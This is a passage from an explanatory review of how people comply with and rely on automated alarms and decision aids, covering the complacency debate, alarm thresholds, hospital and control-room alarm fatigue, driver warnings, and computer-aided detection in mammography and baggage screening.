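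The benefit is clearer in the individual results from Schuler's reanalysis of the same data. In the second half of the trials with the poorer aid, 14 of the 20 students who knew the predictive values relied on nearly every silence, and 11 checked nearly every alarm. Among those who knew the overall accuracy, nine checked nearly every alarm but only two relied on nearly every silence. Separate figures for alarms and silence seem to help people treat the two differently.

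In a further experiment with 78 students, Schuler found much weaker effects. The aid had a PPV of 0.67 and an NPV of 0.75. One group knew these values as percentages, another knew them as frequencies (the number correct out of a total), and a third did not know them in advance. The information made no significant difference to total scores or to average rates of blind compliance and reliance. Informed students seemed to settle into their habits sooner, while uninformed students were still changing theirs at the end. The comparison between informed and uninformed students was not fully randomised, because the data for the uninformed group came from the earlier experiment.

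Feedback after every trial probably helped the uninformed students catch up. Operators who get a few alarms a week, and may never learn which ones were true, would benefit more from being told the predictive values at the start.

### Alarms with more than one level

A system's PPV is an average over all its alarms. Some come from readings far beyond the threshold and are probably true, while others come from readings only just past it. An ordinary alarm sounds the same in both cases, but a likelihood alarm has two or more levels, such as "warning" for a probable failure and "caution" for a possible one.

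Suppose a system with a PPV of 0.3 gives 100 alarms, 30 of them true. An operator who cannot check the alarms and ignores them all is right 70 times. The designer could divide the same alarms into 30 warnings, of which 24 are true, and 70 cautions, of which six are true. An operator who obeys the warnings and ignores the cautions would then be right 88 times without checking any. If the operator can check, the levels also show where a check is most likely to be useful.

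In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey propose likelihood alarms because ordinary alarms encourage some operators to ignore them, which harms safety, and others to check every one, which reduces productivity. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey regard likelihood alarms and access to the raw data as two ways of giving operators the information they need to avoid the cry-wolf effect.

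Laboratory results are encouraging but mixed. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found that people made the fewest wrong decisions with a four-stage system, more with a three-stage system and the most with an ordinary two-state alarm. In an early experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), which Schuler describes, six students monitored numbers while doing a tracking task. Four-level alarms were better than ordinary ones only when the tracking task was difficult. This makes sense if four-level alarms mainly save attention, since someone with time to spare can examine the numbers anyway.

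Fletcher and colleagues (2017) found no such gain when participants looked for targets in simulated sonar returns. Rings on the display showed how likely each return was to be a target, but they did not improve participants' overall ability to tell targets from noise. The rings did change how readily participants reported a target and where they directed their attention, so participants had noticed the information.

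## When is it over-reliance, and when under-reliance?

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Misuse can lead people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse means relying on an aid less than is warranted, as when operators stop answering a useful alarm because it has so often been false.

The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" describe how much a person depends on automation overall. They don't distinguish mistakes in responding to alarms from mistakes made while the alarms are silent. Applying them also requires knowing how much reliance would have been right, and this requirement is central to a long dispute about complacency, the best-known form of over-reliance.

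### The case that reliable aids make people complacent

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation calls for. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh provided the first experimental evidence of it in 1993. Their participants, who were not pilots, used an earlier version of the flight simulation that Onnasch and colleagues later used to test engineering students. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in if it failed to deal with a fault.

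When participants monitored the gauges by hand, they detected over 70 per cent of faults. When automation did the monitoring and they had the other two tasks to do, they caught a much smaller share of the faults it missed. This decline disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task, so they were evidently able to see the faults. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, add that the effect was greatest when the automation's reliability was high and constant.

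Molloy and Parasuraman made the task more like real supervisory work in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Onnasch and colleagues report that people again detected fewer of the automation's misses when the system was highly reliable. Bailey and Scerbo found the same in 2007 with systems up to 99.7 per cent reliable. Their automation also corrected the faults it found, so participants had to act only when it missed one. The experiment therefore tested what people do when no alarm sounds, but not their compliance with alarms.

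In all these experiments, people with other work to do caught a smaller share of a reliable aid's misses. It is less clear that they were making a mistake. Onnasch and colleagues list the 1993 experiment among those suggesting that people adjust their monitoring almost ideally to an aid's reliability.

### What a missed failure proves

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged the idea of complacency in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). They wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Even an operator who divides attention among several tasks in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Moray and Inagaki argued that operators are complacent only if they check less often than the best rate, whether or not they miss anything.

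According to SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, whether air traffic controllers detect a signal depends partly on how clearly it stands out and how much evidence they want before they act. Both factors are separate from how often they look.

The engineering students' task shows how much force the objection has. An engine failure there lasted ten seconds. Suppose a student looks at the gauges at random moments, an average of *r* times a second. The chance that no look falls within those ten seconds is *e*^(−10*r*). Let *c* be the steering performance the student loses with each look, *V* the value of catching a failure, and *p* the chance that a failure the alarm misses begins in any given ten-second period. More frequent looks are worthwhile until the benefit of one more look equals its cost. At that point:

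Share of the alarm's misses that the student also misses = *c* / (*pV*)

If catching a failure is worth 120 looks, the results for two of the alarms are:

| | Best alarm | Poorest alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm's misses per ten-minute block | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of a miss in ten seconds (*p*) | 1/60 | 1/12 |
| Best average gap between looks | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Alarm's misses that the student also misses | 50% | 10% |

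A student who looked exactly as often as is best would notice only half of the failures that the best alarm missed. If catching a failure were worth fewer than 60 looks, the best policy with that alarm would be never to look, and a student who followed it would notice none of those failures.

The value of 120 is invented, and the students were never given one. But for any fixed value, the best policy is to look less often when the alarm is better, and so to catch a smaller share of its misses. A complacent person would do the same, so the results from Bailey and Scerbo, like those from 1993, can't establish complacency by themselves.

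### The reply from attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained complacency by where people direct their attention. It occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and operators tend to favour the manual tasks. Under this account, researchers can measure attention before anything goes wrong, so they no longer have to infer complacency from the missed failures it is meant to explain. Merritt and colleagues also criticise that circular reasoning.

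Eye-tracking research supports the account. Merritt and colleagues describe a study in which operators who missed the automation's errors had looked at the relevant part of the screen less than those who caught them. Two attempts to fix the problem by moving the monitoring display to the centre of the screen failed, which suggests distance from the other tasks was not the main cause.

This addresses the circularity but not the argument about the best checking rate. An operator with a good alarm should check the gauges less often than one without, so checking less is not necessarily a fault. Parasuraman and Manzey acknowledge that favouring manual tasks may be rational, particularly when the aid is highly reliable.

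People may also stop attending without deciding to. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots flew approaches in a simulator and reported what they were thinking about. When more of the flying was automated and the pilots didn't need to interact with the automation, they thought more about unrelated matters, though they could have been planning the rest of the flight. An operator might have a sensible idea of how often to check but forget to check because their mind has wandered.

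Mind wandering is not a good explanation for the 1993 results, because it should have been at least as common when participants only had to watch. It could matter more on a long, quiet shift. Gouraud and colleagues do not settle whether complacency encourages mind wandering or the reverse.

### Which experiments meet the stricter test?

To show complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense, researchers must record how often people check and find that they check less often than the best rate. That rate depends on how much each kind of mistake matters, which the people being studied must know. The 1993 experiment and Bailey and Scerbo's do not qualify because, as Onnasch and colleagues point out, both judged monitoring by performance alone. The eye-tracking experiments with drone pilots and engineering students recorded where people looked, but did not specify how much a missed failure mattered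 compared with a lapse in the other tasks, so nobody can calculate a best rate for them.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses this problem with a model that assigns a cost to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation. When applied to earlier data, the model assigned a higher cost to the way people monitored constant, highly reliable automation. But these people became more efficient over time, which, according to the paper, is inconsistent with complacency.

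That conclusion is plausible, since growing complacency should make monitoring worse, but people can improve and still check too little. A high cost could also come from looking too often or at the wrong moments. The model's best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, whereas in the calculation above the best strategy depends on how many failures the alarm misses. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on which costs the researcher includes.

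Schuler's experiments and the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues come closer to passing the test. A points system set the costs, and the computer recorded every check. The available estimates suggest that people often checked more than was worthwhile, including when no alarm was sounding, which is the opposite of complacency.

These results don't show that complacency is rare at work, because failures in the experiments were frequent, sessions were short, and a miss lost no more points than a false alarm. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in ten million hours of use, which is more than 1,100 years of continuous operation. Nobody could learn that rate from experience, and how often an operator should check would depend almost entirely on how bad a failure would be.

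Foroughi and colleagues' experiment with three displays allows a weaker test that doesn't require knowing the exact best rate of checking. Participants looked about equally at displays of different reliability, which suggests that they checked in the wrong places, but not that they checked too little overall.

### How joint performance can rise as a person's own detection falls

A person who is worse at catching an aid's misses may still be part of a better team. If the alarm catches a share *h* of failures, the operator answers every alarm, and the operator catches a share *q* of the failures that the alarm misses, then:

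Joint detection = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *q*

An increase in *h* raises the first term and leaves fewer failures for the person to find, so joint detection can rise even if *q* falls. This happened in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, where average joint detection rose from 91 per cent with the poorest alarm to 96 per cent with the best. With these totals, the formula implies that the share of the alarm's misses that students caught fell from about 70 to 33 per cent. In their first report of the experiment, the researchers counted a smaller fall, from 75 to 51 per cent, presumably because students did not answer quite every alarm.

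When an aid is very reliable, the person adds very little to the total that the two detect together. If someone using Bailey and Scerbo's 99.7 per cent reliable system caught none of its misses, someone using the 87 per cent system would have to catch about 98 per cent of its misses to match that total. If joint detection were all that mattered, the more reliable system would almost certainly be the better choice, even if it made people much less watchful.

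But joint detection gives all failures equal weight and is calculated as if the alarm will keep working. If the best alarm in the students' task had stopped working without anyone noticing, *h* would have dropped to zero, and students who kept to their usual rate would have caught only about a third to a half of failures. Students who had never had an alarm caught 73 per cent. A drop in a person's own detection is therefore most serious when an aid may break down completely, or when the few failures it misses are the most dangerous.

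### The 70 per cent threshold

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 22 studies to see how joint performance depends on an aid's reliability. According to Onnasch and colleagues' summary, joint performance rose steadily with reliability, but people did worse with the aid than without automation when its reliability was below about 70 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this threshold was 65 to 75 per cent.

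The interval expresses uncertainty about the average crossing point and doesn't mean that every aid becomes useless somewhere between 65 and 75 per cent. The students' poorest alarm caught 68.75 per cent of failures, yet students detected far more failures with it than with no alarm. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that the kind of error explains this. Their alarm never gave a false warning, so students had no reason to ignore it. Wickens and Dixon, by contrast, included studies of false alarms as well as misses.

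Researchers also define reliability in different ways. Onnasch and colleagues defined it as the share of failures that the alarm caught, while Wickens and Colcombe, in their cockpit experiments, defined it as the share of all aircraft, dangerous or not, that the alert classified correctly. By the cockpit definition, an alarm that never sounded would be 99 per cent reliable in a plant where failures occur in 1 per cent of intervals.

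Two aids can call for different behaviour even when their reliability is defined in the same way and has the same value. Both of Wickens and Colcombe's on-off alerts were 75 per cent reliable. One had a PPV of 0.78 and an NPV of 0.71, and the other had a PPV of 0.72 and an NPV of 0.82. Pilots had more reason to trust the first alert when it sounded and the second when it was silent.

The threshold should also depend on how well people do without help. An alarm that catches 70 per cent of failures offers little to someone who would catch 92 per cent alone, but a lot to someone too busy to catch more than 40 per cent. A heavy workload can also make a poor alarm more harmful. Wickens and colleagues tested drone pilots with an alert that was prone to missing failures. These pilots reported as many failures as unaided pilots in calm flight but far fewer than unaided pilots in busy periods, although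 the alert was equally reliable throughout.

The 70 per cent figure is therefore a useful warning that a poor aid can be worse than none, but designers shouldn't use it as a pass mark. They would do better to measure how people perform without the aid in the conditions where they will use it, and then compare joint detection and performance on the other tasks.

### Four possible diagnoses

Separating what operators do after an alarm from what they do in silence gives four ways of getting dependence wrong.

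| | Depends too much | Depends too little |
|---|---|---|
| **After an alarm** | Obeys too readily | Ignores too readily |
| **During silence** | Checks too little | Checks too much |

The usual vocabulary can blur over-reliance and under-reliance together. Merritt and colleagues' summary of the failures that result from complacency includes both not acting on an accurate signal and following a flawed system. The first may come from ignoring a true alarm and the second from obeying a false one. These are opposite problems, and advice that helped with one could make the other worse.

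To establish that an operator obeys alarms too readily, researchers need to show that the operator acted without checking when a check was available and worthwhile, or acted on an alarm that was not worth acting on at all. A high response rate is not enough, because it can be right to act on every alarm, even if most are false, when a missed failure would be very harmful and the operator has no way to check. The clearest evidence is an operator following a false alarm even though raw data in plain view clearly contradict it.

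Operators ignore alarms too readily when they notice an alarm and dismiss it without a check, even though the expected harm of ignoring it is greater than the effort of responding. An unanswered alarm isn't enough to show this, because the operator may not have heard it or may have planned to deal with it later, as the nurses in intensive care seemed to do. Students in the chemical plant who ignored alarms with a PPV of 0.1 were not making this mistake, because a miss lost them no more points than a false alarm.

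To show that operators check too little, a study must record how often they check while the alarm is silent and compare that with the best rate for the task, as Moray and Inagaki argued. A comparison group without the alarm helps to show whether the alarm is causing the neglect.

When researchers can't calculate the best rate, they could change how often people check and measure the effect. Suppose they prompt one group to look at the gauges every 20 seconds and let another group choose when to look. If the prompted group does better across all its tasks, the other group was probably checking too little or at poor times. The experiment would still need a score that weights each task properly and prompts that cause little disruption.

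Someone who checks too much will look like an excellent monitor if the researcher counts only detected failures. The extra checking hurts performance on the concurrent task, so the researcher must show that fewer checks would have improved that task more than they reduced detection. In several of Dixon's experiments, people with miss-prone alarms did worse on the concurrent task than people with no alarm, which Onnasch and colleagues interpret as this kind of overcompensation.

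That comparison is a useful sign because people with an alarm could ignore it and work as if unaided, but it doesn't identify the cause. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues with the hard-to-read gauge, students with the miss-prone alarm were worse than unaided students at both steering and detecting failures, though extra checking alone should have improved their detection.

### Why one trust score cannot tell them apart

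An operator can have two of these problems at once. If she ignores most alarms but never checks the gauges when the alarm is silent, she depends too little on the alarm's sound and too much on its silence. Her answer on a single trust scale might then fall near the middle and look healthy. Another operator might obey every alarm and also check the gauges constantly for fear of missing something. He could give the same rating, although he does the opposite in both situations.

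Trust ratings also leave out the consequences of mistakes. An operator may correctly judge that an alarm is right half the time, but whether to act on it depends on how much harm a needless response would do compared with a missed failure.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, recorded trust ratings and behaviour in the same people. Eighty students sorted products as intact or faulty by judging the length of bars in a picture, first alone and then with an aid. The better aid's cues were right 90 per cent of the time, and the poorer aid's 70 per cent. Half of the students learned after each decision whether they had been right. Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance and reliance by how far each cue shifted a student's cutoff from its unaided position.

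| | Better aid, feedback | Better aid, no feedback | Poorer aid, feedback | Poorer aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after use (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Compliance | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sensitivity with the aid (*d′*) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Feedback increased compliance and reliance but had no significant effect on trust ratings, so the ratings alone would not have shown the change in behaviour. Trust after training correlated with later reliance (0.31, or about a tenth of the variation) but not significantly with compliance. These correlations are weaker evidence against a single trust score than the feedback result is, because Wiczorek and Meyer did not report a test of whether they differed.

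The students' unaided sensitivity was about 1.8, so those with the poorer aid did worse than they had alone. Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that students had underused the better aid and overused the poorer one. The first conclusion is well supported when students had no feedback. If both kinds of error lose the same amount, the best shift after a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time is ln 9 / 1.8, or about 1.2, but these students shifted by only 0.8 and 0.6.

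The second conclusion is less certain. If the poorer aid's errors were unrelated to the students' own, its cues still contained useful information, and the best shift was ln(7/3) / 1.8, or about 0.5. On average, students shifted by roughly this much or less. They may have done worse for another reason, such as examining the pictures less carefully once they had help. Poor joint performance alone therefore doesn't show that people obeyed an aid too readily.

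General attitudes to automation aren't enough to tell over-reliance from under-reliance either. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations with a heavy workload. An older questionnaire on complacency had mostly covered trust in technologies such as cash machines. Their new questionnaire also covered attitudes to monitoring, and those answers had a correlation of −0.42 with complacency in the imagined situations. The answers improved predictions of complacency even after the researchers had allowed for people's general tendency to trust machines.

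This suggests that willingness to monitor is partly separate from trust. The evidence is only preliminary, because people were predicting their own behaviour, and those who say monitoring is important will naturally also say they would do it often. Even an accurate prediction of how often someone checks would not show whether that was too often or too rarely for a particular job.

The right remedy depends on the diagnosis. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can lead people to misunderstand the causes of errors and choose ineffective solutions. Organisations often respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. An instruction to watch the gauges more closely might help an operator who has been checking too little by choice. It is less likely to help someone whose mind wanders, and an operator who already checks at the best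 rate would have to neglect more important work to follow it.

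## Does the pattern hold at work and with AI aids?

Most participants in these experiments were students who saw a failure every few minutes and lost only points for a mistake. At work, failures are rare, staff are trained, and mistakes have real consequences. Field studies can show how people respond to alarms, because monitors log when an alarm sounded and often when someone answered it. Few studies record what people do when no alarm sounds, so the workplace evidence is much stronger for compliance than for reliance.

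### Hospital alarms

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites estimates that 85 to 99.4 per cent of clinical alarms are invalid, which implies a PPV between 0.006 and 0.15. At a PPV of 0.15, an alarm is worth answering if ignoring a real one would do at least about six times as much harm as a needless visit. At 0.006, it would have to do about 166 times as much harm. Slow responses may therefore be reasonable for some kinds of alarm and dangerous for others.

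They also cite a figure of up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care, or about 15 an hour, which is close to the 17 an hour that Bitan and colleagues logged in a neonatal unit. They cite Drew and colleagues (2014) and Bonafide and colleagues (2015) as evidence that the cry-wolf effect slows staff's response to real events. Slower responses do not prove that staff distrust the alarms, because a ward with many alarms probably also has many sick patients and busy nurses. Response times also measure only compliance.

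Two hospital studies described earlier come closer to covering both behaviours. Bitan and colleagues recorded when nurses treated infants, whether or not an alarm had sounded, but not when a nurse looked at an infant and decided to do nothing. The physicians in Vashitz and colleagues' study complied with reminders but showed no reliance, so they apparently did not treat the absence of a reminder as a sign that a patient needed nothing. However, a reminder about treatment guidelines is much less urgent than an alarm.

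### Control rooms

Cybersecurity teams also receive more alerts than they can handle. Conklin and colleagues cite figures from the security company Vectra AI showing that the average team receives 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67 per cent of them, and considers 83 per cent false. Analysts learn to ignore the kinds of alert that ordinary local activity explains. This can be sensible if those alerts have a much lower PPV than the rest, but an intruder could hide among them.

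Their own concern is the sailor who monitors a submarine's computer network. Some of its alerts report faults that the crew cannot repair at sea, and some never clear. They propose software, still untested, that would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels, then hold back low-value alerts at busy times. Because this filtering might make the sailor complacent, the software would also require a human to review a sample of the cases it could handle alone.

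*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) describes a field study of a nuclear power plant in which operators tightened alarm limits, or set extra alarms, when they suspected that a reading was drifting. An alarm would then alert them, so they did not have to remember to check the reading. This is good evidence that experienced staff monitor on their own initiative, but it does not show whether they check less when their alarms are better.

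An operator who checks often will anticipate many alarms. These alarms may be correct, but the operator learns nothing new from them, and their sound interrupts other work. Herdt and colleagues tested a system that quietened anticipated alarms. Twenty-four engineering students watched recordings of a simulated plant and clicked on any reading they expected to set off an alarm within four seconds. On a second screen, they had to keep the water in a tank between 20 and 60 per cent of its capacity.

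An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. If a student had looked at a reading at least twice between one and four seconds before its alarm, and the reading's behaviour made the alarm predictable, the system left out the chime and showed a yellow outline instead of a full yellow highlight. One of the system's three versions judged predictability by how close the reading was to its limit, another by how much it had fluctuated, and the third by whether its trend would take it past the limit.

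None of the versions significantly improved performance, although students preferred them to ordinary alarms. Quiet alarms tended to coincide with correct predictions (odds ratio 3.9, 95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6.7), but an odds ratio does not show how often the system quietened an alarm that the student had not expected. A person can look at a reading without taking it in, and a quiet alarm could then be almost as easy to overlook as a miss. The eye tracker recorded unprompted looks, but the experiment used them to control the alarms rather than to measure reliance. The students also had an unusual reason to look, because their task was to predict alarms.

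Ordinary control-room logs may be a more practical source of evidence. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The simulator logged which alarms they acknowledged or silenced, how quickly they acted, and how many procedures and process screens they opened. In a working plant, the number of screens opened while no alarm was active would be a rough count of unprompted checks. Amazu and colleagues instead used the logs to predict whether people would handle an alarm correctly. Each fault began 60 seconds into the session, which left little normal operation to study.

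### Drivers and unreliable warnings

Driving provides one of the few field results that may show both compliance and reliance. Song and Wolfe (2026) report in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* that studies of police data found fewer crashes among cars with forward collision warnings. In an on-road study by Zhu and colleagues, the warnings helped drivers react faster when they were too close to the car ahead, but drivers also tended to follow at shorter distances. The faster reactions are compliance, and the shorter distances could be reliance if drivers took less care because they expected a warning in time.

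Song and Wolfe ran two experiments to test how much errors reduce a warning's usefulness. In the first, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds, each containing a real hazard, and indicated whether the hazard was on the left or right. In one block of trials, three short beeps sounded 500 or 250 milliseconds before the hazard began, as it began, or 100 milliseconds after, though one clip in five had no beeps. Another block had no warnings.

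Even the late beeps helped drivers locate the hazard sooner. On average, drivers located it 77 milliseconds after it began when the warning came 500 milliseconds early, and 289 milliseconds after when the warning came at the same time as the hazard. With the earliest warning, they were about 400 milliseconds faster than with no warning, while accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points and stayed above 90 per cent.

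When the system missed a hazard, drivers reacted about as quickly as they did in the block without warnings. This is weak evidence that drivers don't rely on silence, because every clip contained a hazard and they had no reason to take silence as a sign that the road was safe.

In the second experiment, only half of the clips contained a hazard, and the warnings included false alarms. The 48 drivers pressed a key as soon as they detected a hazard. Each driver saw 200 clips with the warning system, which sounded in 100 of them. For one group, the system was right 80 per cent of the time, both when it sounded and when it stayed silent. For the other group, it was right 50 per cent of the time in both cases, which is no better than guessing.

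| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, better system | Experiment 2, worthless system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with a hazard | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| PPV | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| NPV | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Effect of a true warning | Faster response | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Neither system helped drivers detect hazards. A Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that the warnings had no effect, by about 12 to 1 for response time and 19 to 1 for accuracy. Drivers were also no slower when the system missed a hazard, so there was no sign that they relied on the warnings. After a false alarm, they were quicker to report, once the clip had ended, that there had been no hazard, which shows that they still heard the beeps.

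Song and Wolfe think that false alarms led drivers to ignore the warnings. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in how often hazards occurred and in what drivers had to do. Drivers in the second experiment were right about 93 per cent of the time, so a warning that was right 80 per cent of the time could not help them much. They also had nothing to do except watch the road, so they could not show reliance on the warning by looking at something else. A driver who was looking at a map might find the same warning useful.

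The number of false alarms may matter as well as their share. Song and Wolfe's drivers heard at least 20 in a session, while several simulator studies with more favourable results had eight or fewer. Drivers also seem to tolerate a needless warning better when they can see what caused it, such as a pedestrian who stops at the kerb. In a simulator study by Fu and colleagues, drivers who had learned to ignore an oversensitive system were less affected when it missed a critical event, as one would expect if false alarms weaken reliance as well as compliance.

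### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Breast screening is the closest workplace parallel to the drone pilot's silent alarm. Professionals called readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall each woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be cancer. An image without marks is like a silent alarm, and the reader can always see the raw data.

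In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 mammography cases both with and without prompts from the R2 ImageChecker software. The prompts had no significant effect on how many cancers they recalled or how many healthy women they correctly cleared. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) wanted to estimate how often readers decide wrongly when the software fails to mark a cancer. The trial included only about 16 such cancers, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed.

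Twenty readers from the trial examined the new set with the prompts. They recalled surprisingly few of the women with cancer, so Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without prompts. The table shows how often each group decided to recall the woman.

| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
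| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 8% | 13% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 6% | 12% |

Readers with the software recalled less than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. They also recalled fewer women in every other row, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly, so reliance on the software may not explain the whole difference. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The groups also differed in profession, with radiologists making up 12 of the 20 readers with the software and six of the 19 without it.

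The cutoff formulas that Wiczorek and colleagues used for the blurred-digit task can roughly allow for this. Applied to the pooled percentages, they give a reliance of about 0.5 for unmarked cases and a compliance of about −0.3 for marked ones. Compliance should be positive if the marks made readers more willing to recall. The simplest explanation is that the readers with prompts were more cautious about recalling anyone. If that accounts for a shift of 0.3 throughout, the absence of marks accounts for only the remaining 0.2 or so. The effect is still in the direction that reliance predicts, but much smaller than the difference between 21 and 46 per cent suggests.

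After six experienced readers reviewed the cancers, Alberdi and colleagues excluded six as probably invisible on a mammogram. Among the remaining unmarked cancers, readers recalled 33 per cent with prompts and 54 per cent without. The difference was still statistically significant, but only five unmarked cancers were left, which is a weak basis for a general conclusion however many people read the mammograms.

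### Were the readers wrong to trust an unmarked image?

The readers had learned about the software in the original trial, where each set of 60 cases included one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked normal cases, so 75 to 92 per cent of unmarked cases were normal. In the new set only 67 per cent were, and nobody told the readers about the change.

Few of the readers seem to have noticed that the software was missing a larger share of cancers. Ten of the 20 completed a questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the share was the same as before. Five thought the prompts were more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. The drone pilots and engineering students whose alarms missed failures had either been warned or had some chance to discover the misses, but these readers had only one session, and their earlier experience with the software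 was misleading.

In routine screening, cancer is rare, so an unmarked image is much more likely to be free of cancer. If one woman in 100 has cancer, and the software leaves 7.5 per cent of cancers and 25 per cent of normal cases unmarked, only about 0.3 per cent of unmarked cases are cancers. A reader who looked a little less closely at unmarked images would rarely miss a cancer, but each miss could be very serious for the woman.

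In a 2009 review, Alberdi and colleagues describe two explanations for the missed cancers besides less careful looking. First, readers may notice a suspicious area but dismiss it because the software did not mark it, although the software's designers meant it to draw attention to areas, not to judge them. Second, a screening service can handle only so many recalls, so if the software leads readers to recall more women, they may compensate by recalling fewer of the doubtful cases it did not mark.

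A reader who searched every image thoroughly could still do both of these, so neither is complacency in the usual sense. The software can also harm detection when readers do not trust it. Processing many false prompts takes time and attention, and readers may miss a correct one among them.

Average results can hide such differences. The 2009 review reports that the software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) presents a statistical method developed to separate these effects, because common ways of assessing computer aids can miss them.

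### Newer AI in breast screening

Radiologists now use more accurate AI, and eye tracking has begun to show how it changes their search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms with and without an AI system that scored suspicious areas from 1 to 100.

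| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (area under the curve) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Cancers recalled | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Normal cases cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast examined | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Reading time per case | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. It improved significantly, although the changes in recalled cancers and cleared cases were not significant. The radiologists looked at about 14 per cent less of the breast and spent more time on lesions, which Gommers and colleagues call a more efficient search.

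The result also fits the pattern expected from reliance, since readers gave less attention to areas where the AI had not directed them, just as drone pilots with a good alert looked less at the gauges. It cannot show whether they looked too little, because the overall figures do not separate cancers the AI missed from those it found. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports the researchers' concern that the change could reflect automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestions.

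Wrong suggestions can also mislead readers, which is a problem of compliance, not reliance. Inside Precision Medicine describes research from Germany and the Netherlands in which radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when the AI gave them inaccurate advice.

All of these readers were professionals, which makes the evidence more relevant than another experiment with students. The work was realistic, but the readers knew they were taking part in a study, and no woman's treatment depended on their decisions. Up to half of the cases were cancers, and failures were not rare.

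### Four messages instead of two

Baggage screening resembles mammography because both involve searching images for something rare and dangerous. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 graduate students searched X-ray images from a simulated underground station for knives, guns and other forbidden items. Thirty per cent of the images contained a forbidden item. The automated system was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, with six students at each level.

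Every student used three forms of advice. The ordinary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". The likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. In the third form, the system hid the images it judged safe, so the student had to rely on its judgment.

With the ordinary alarm, students did better as the system became more reliable, but their advantage over it shrank. Their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 70 per cent higher than the system's own at 70 per cent reliability and about 11 per cent higher at 90 per cent. With the likelihood alarm, students did worst at 90 per cent reliability, where their sensitivity was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone.

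Uncertainty about the extra messages cannot easily explain so large a drop. In 100 images, the most reliable system gave only about 16 "Warning" or "Possible safe" messages. A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and guessed at random on those 16 images would have had a sensitivity of about 2.4. The students must have gone against some "Danger" and "Safe" messages too. Perhaps seeing the system mark some cases as uncertain made them question its other messages, but six people are too few to tell.

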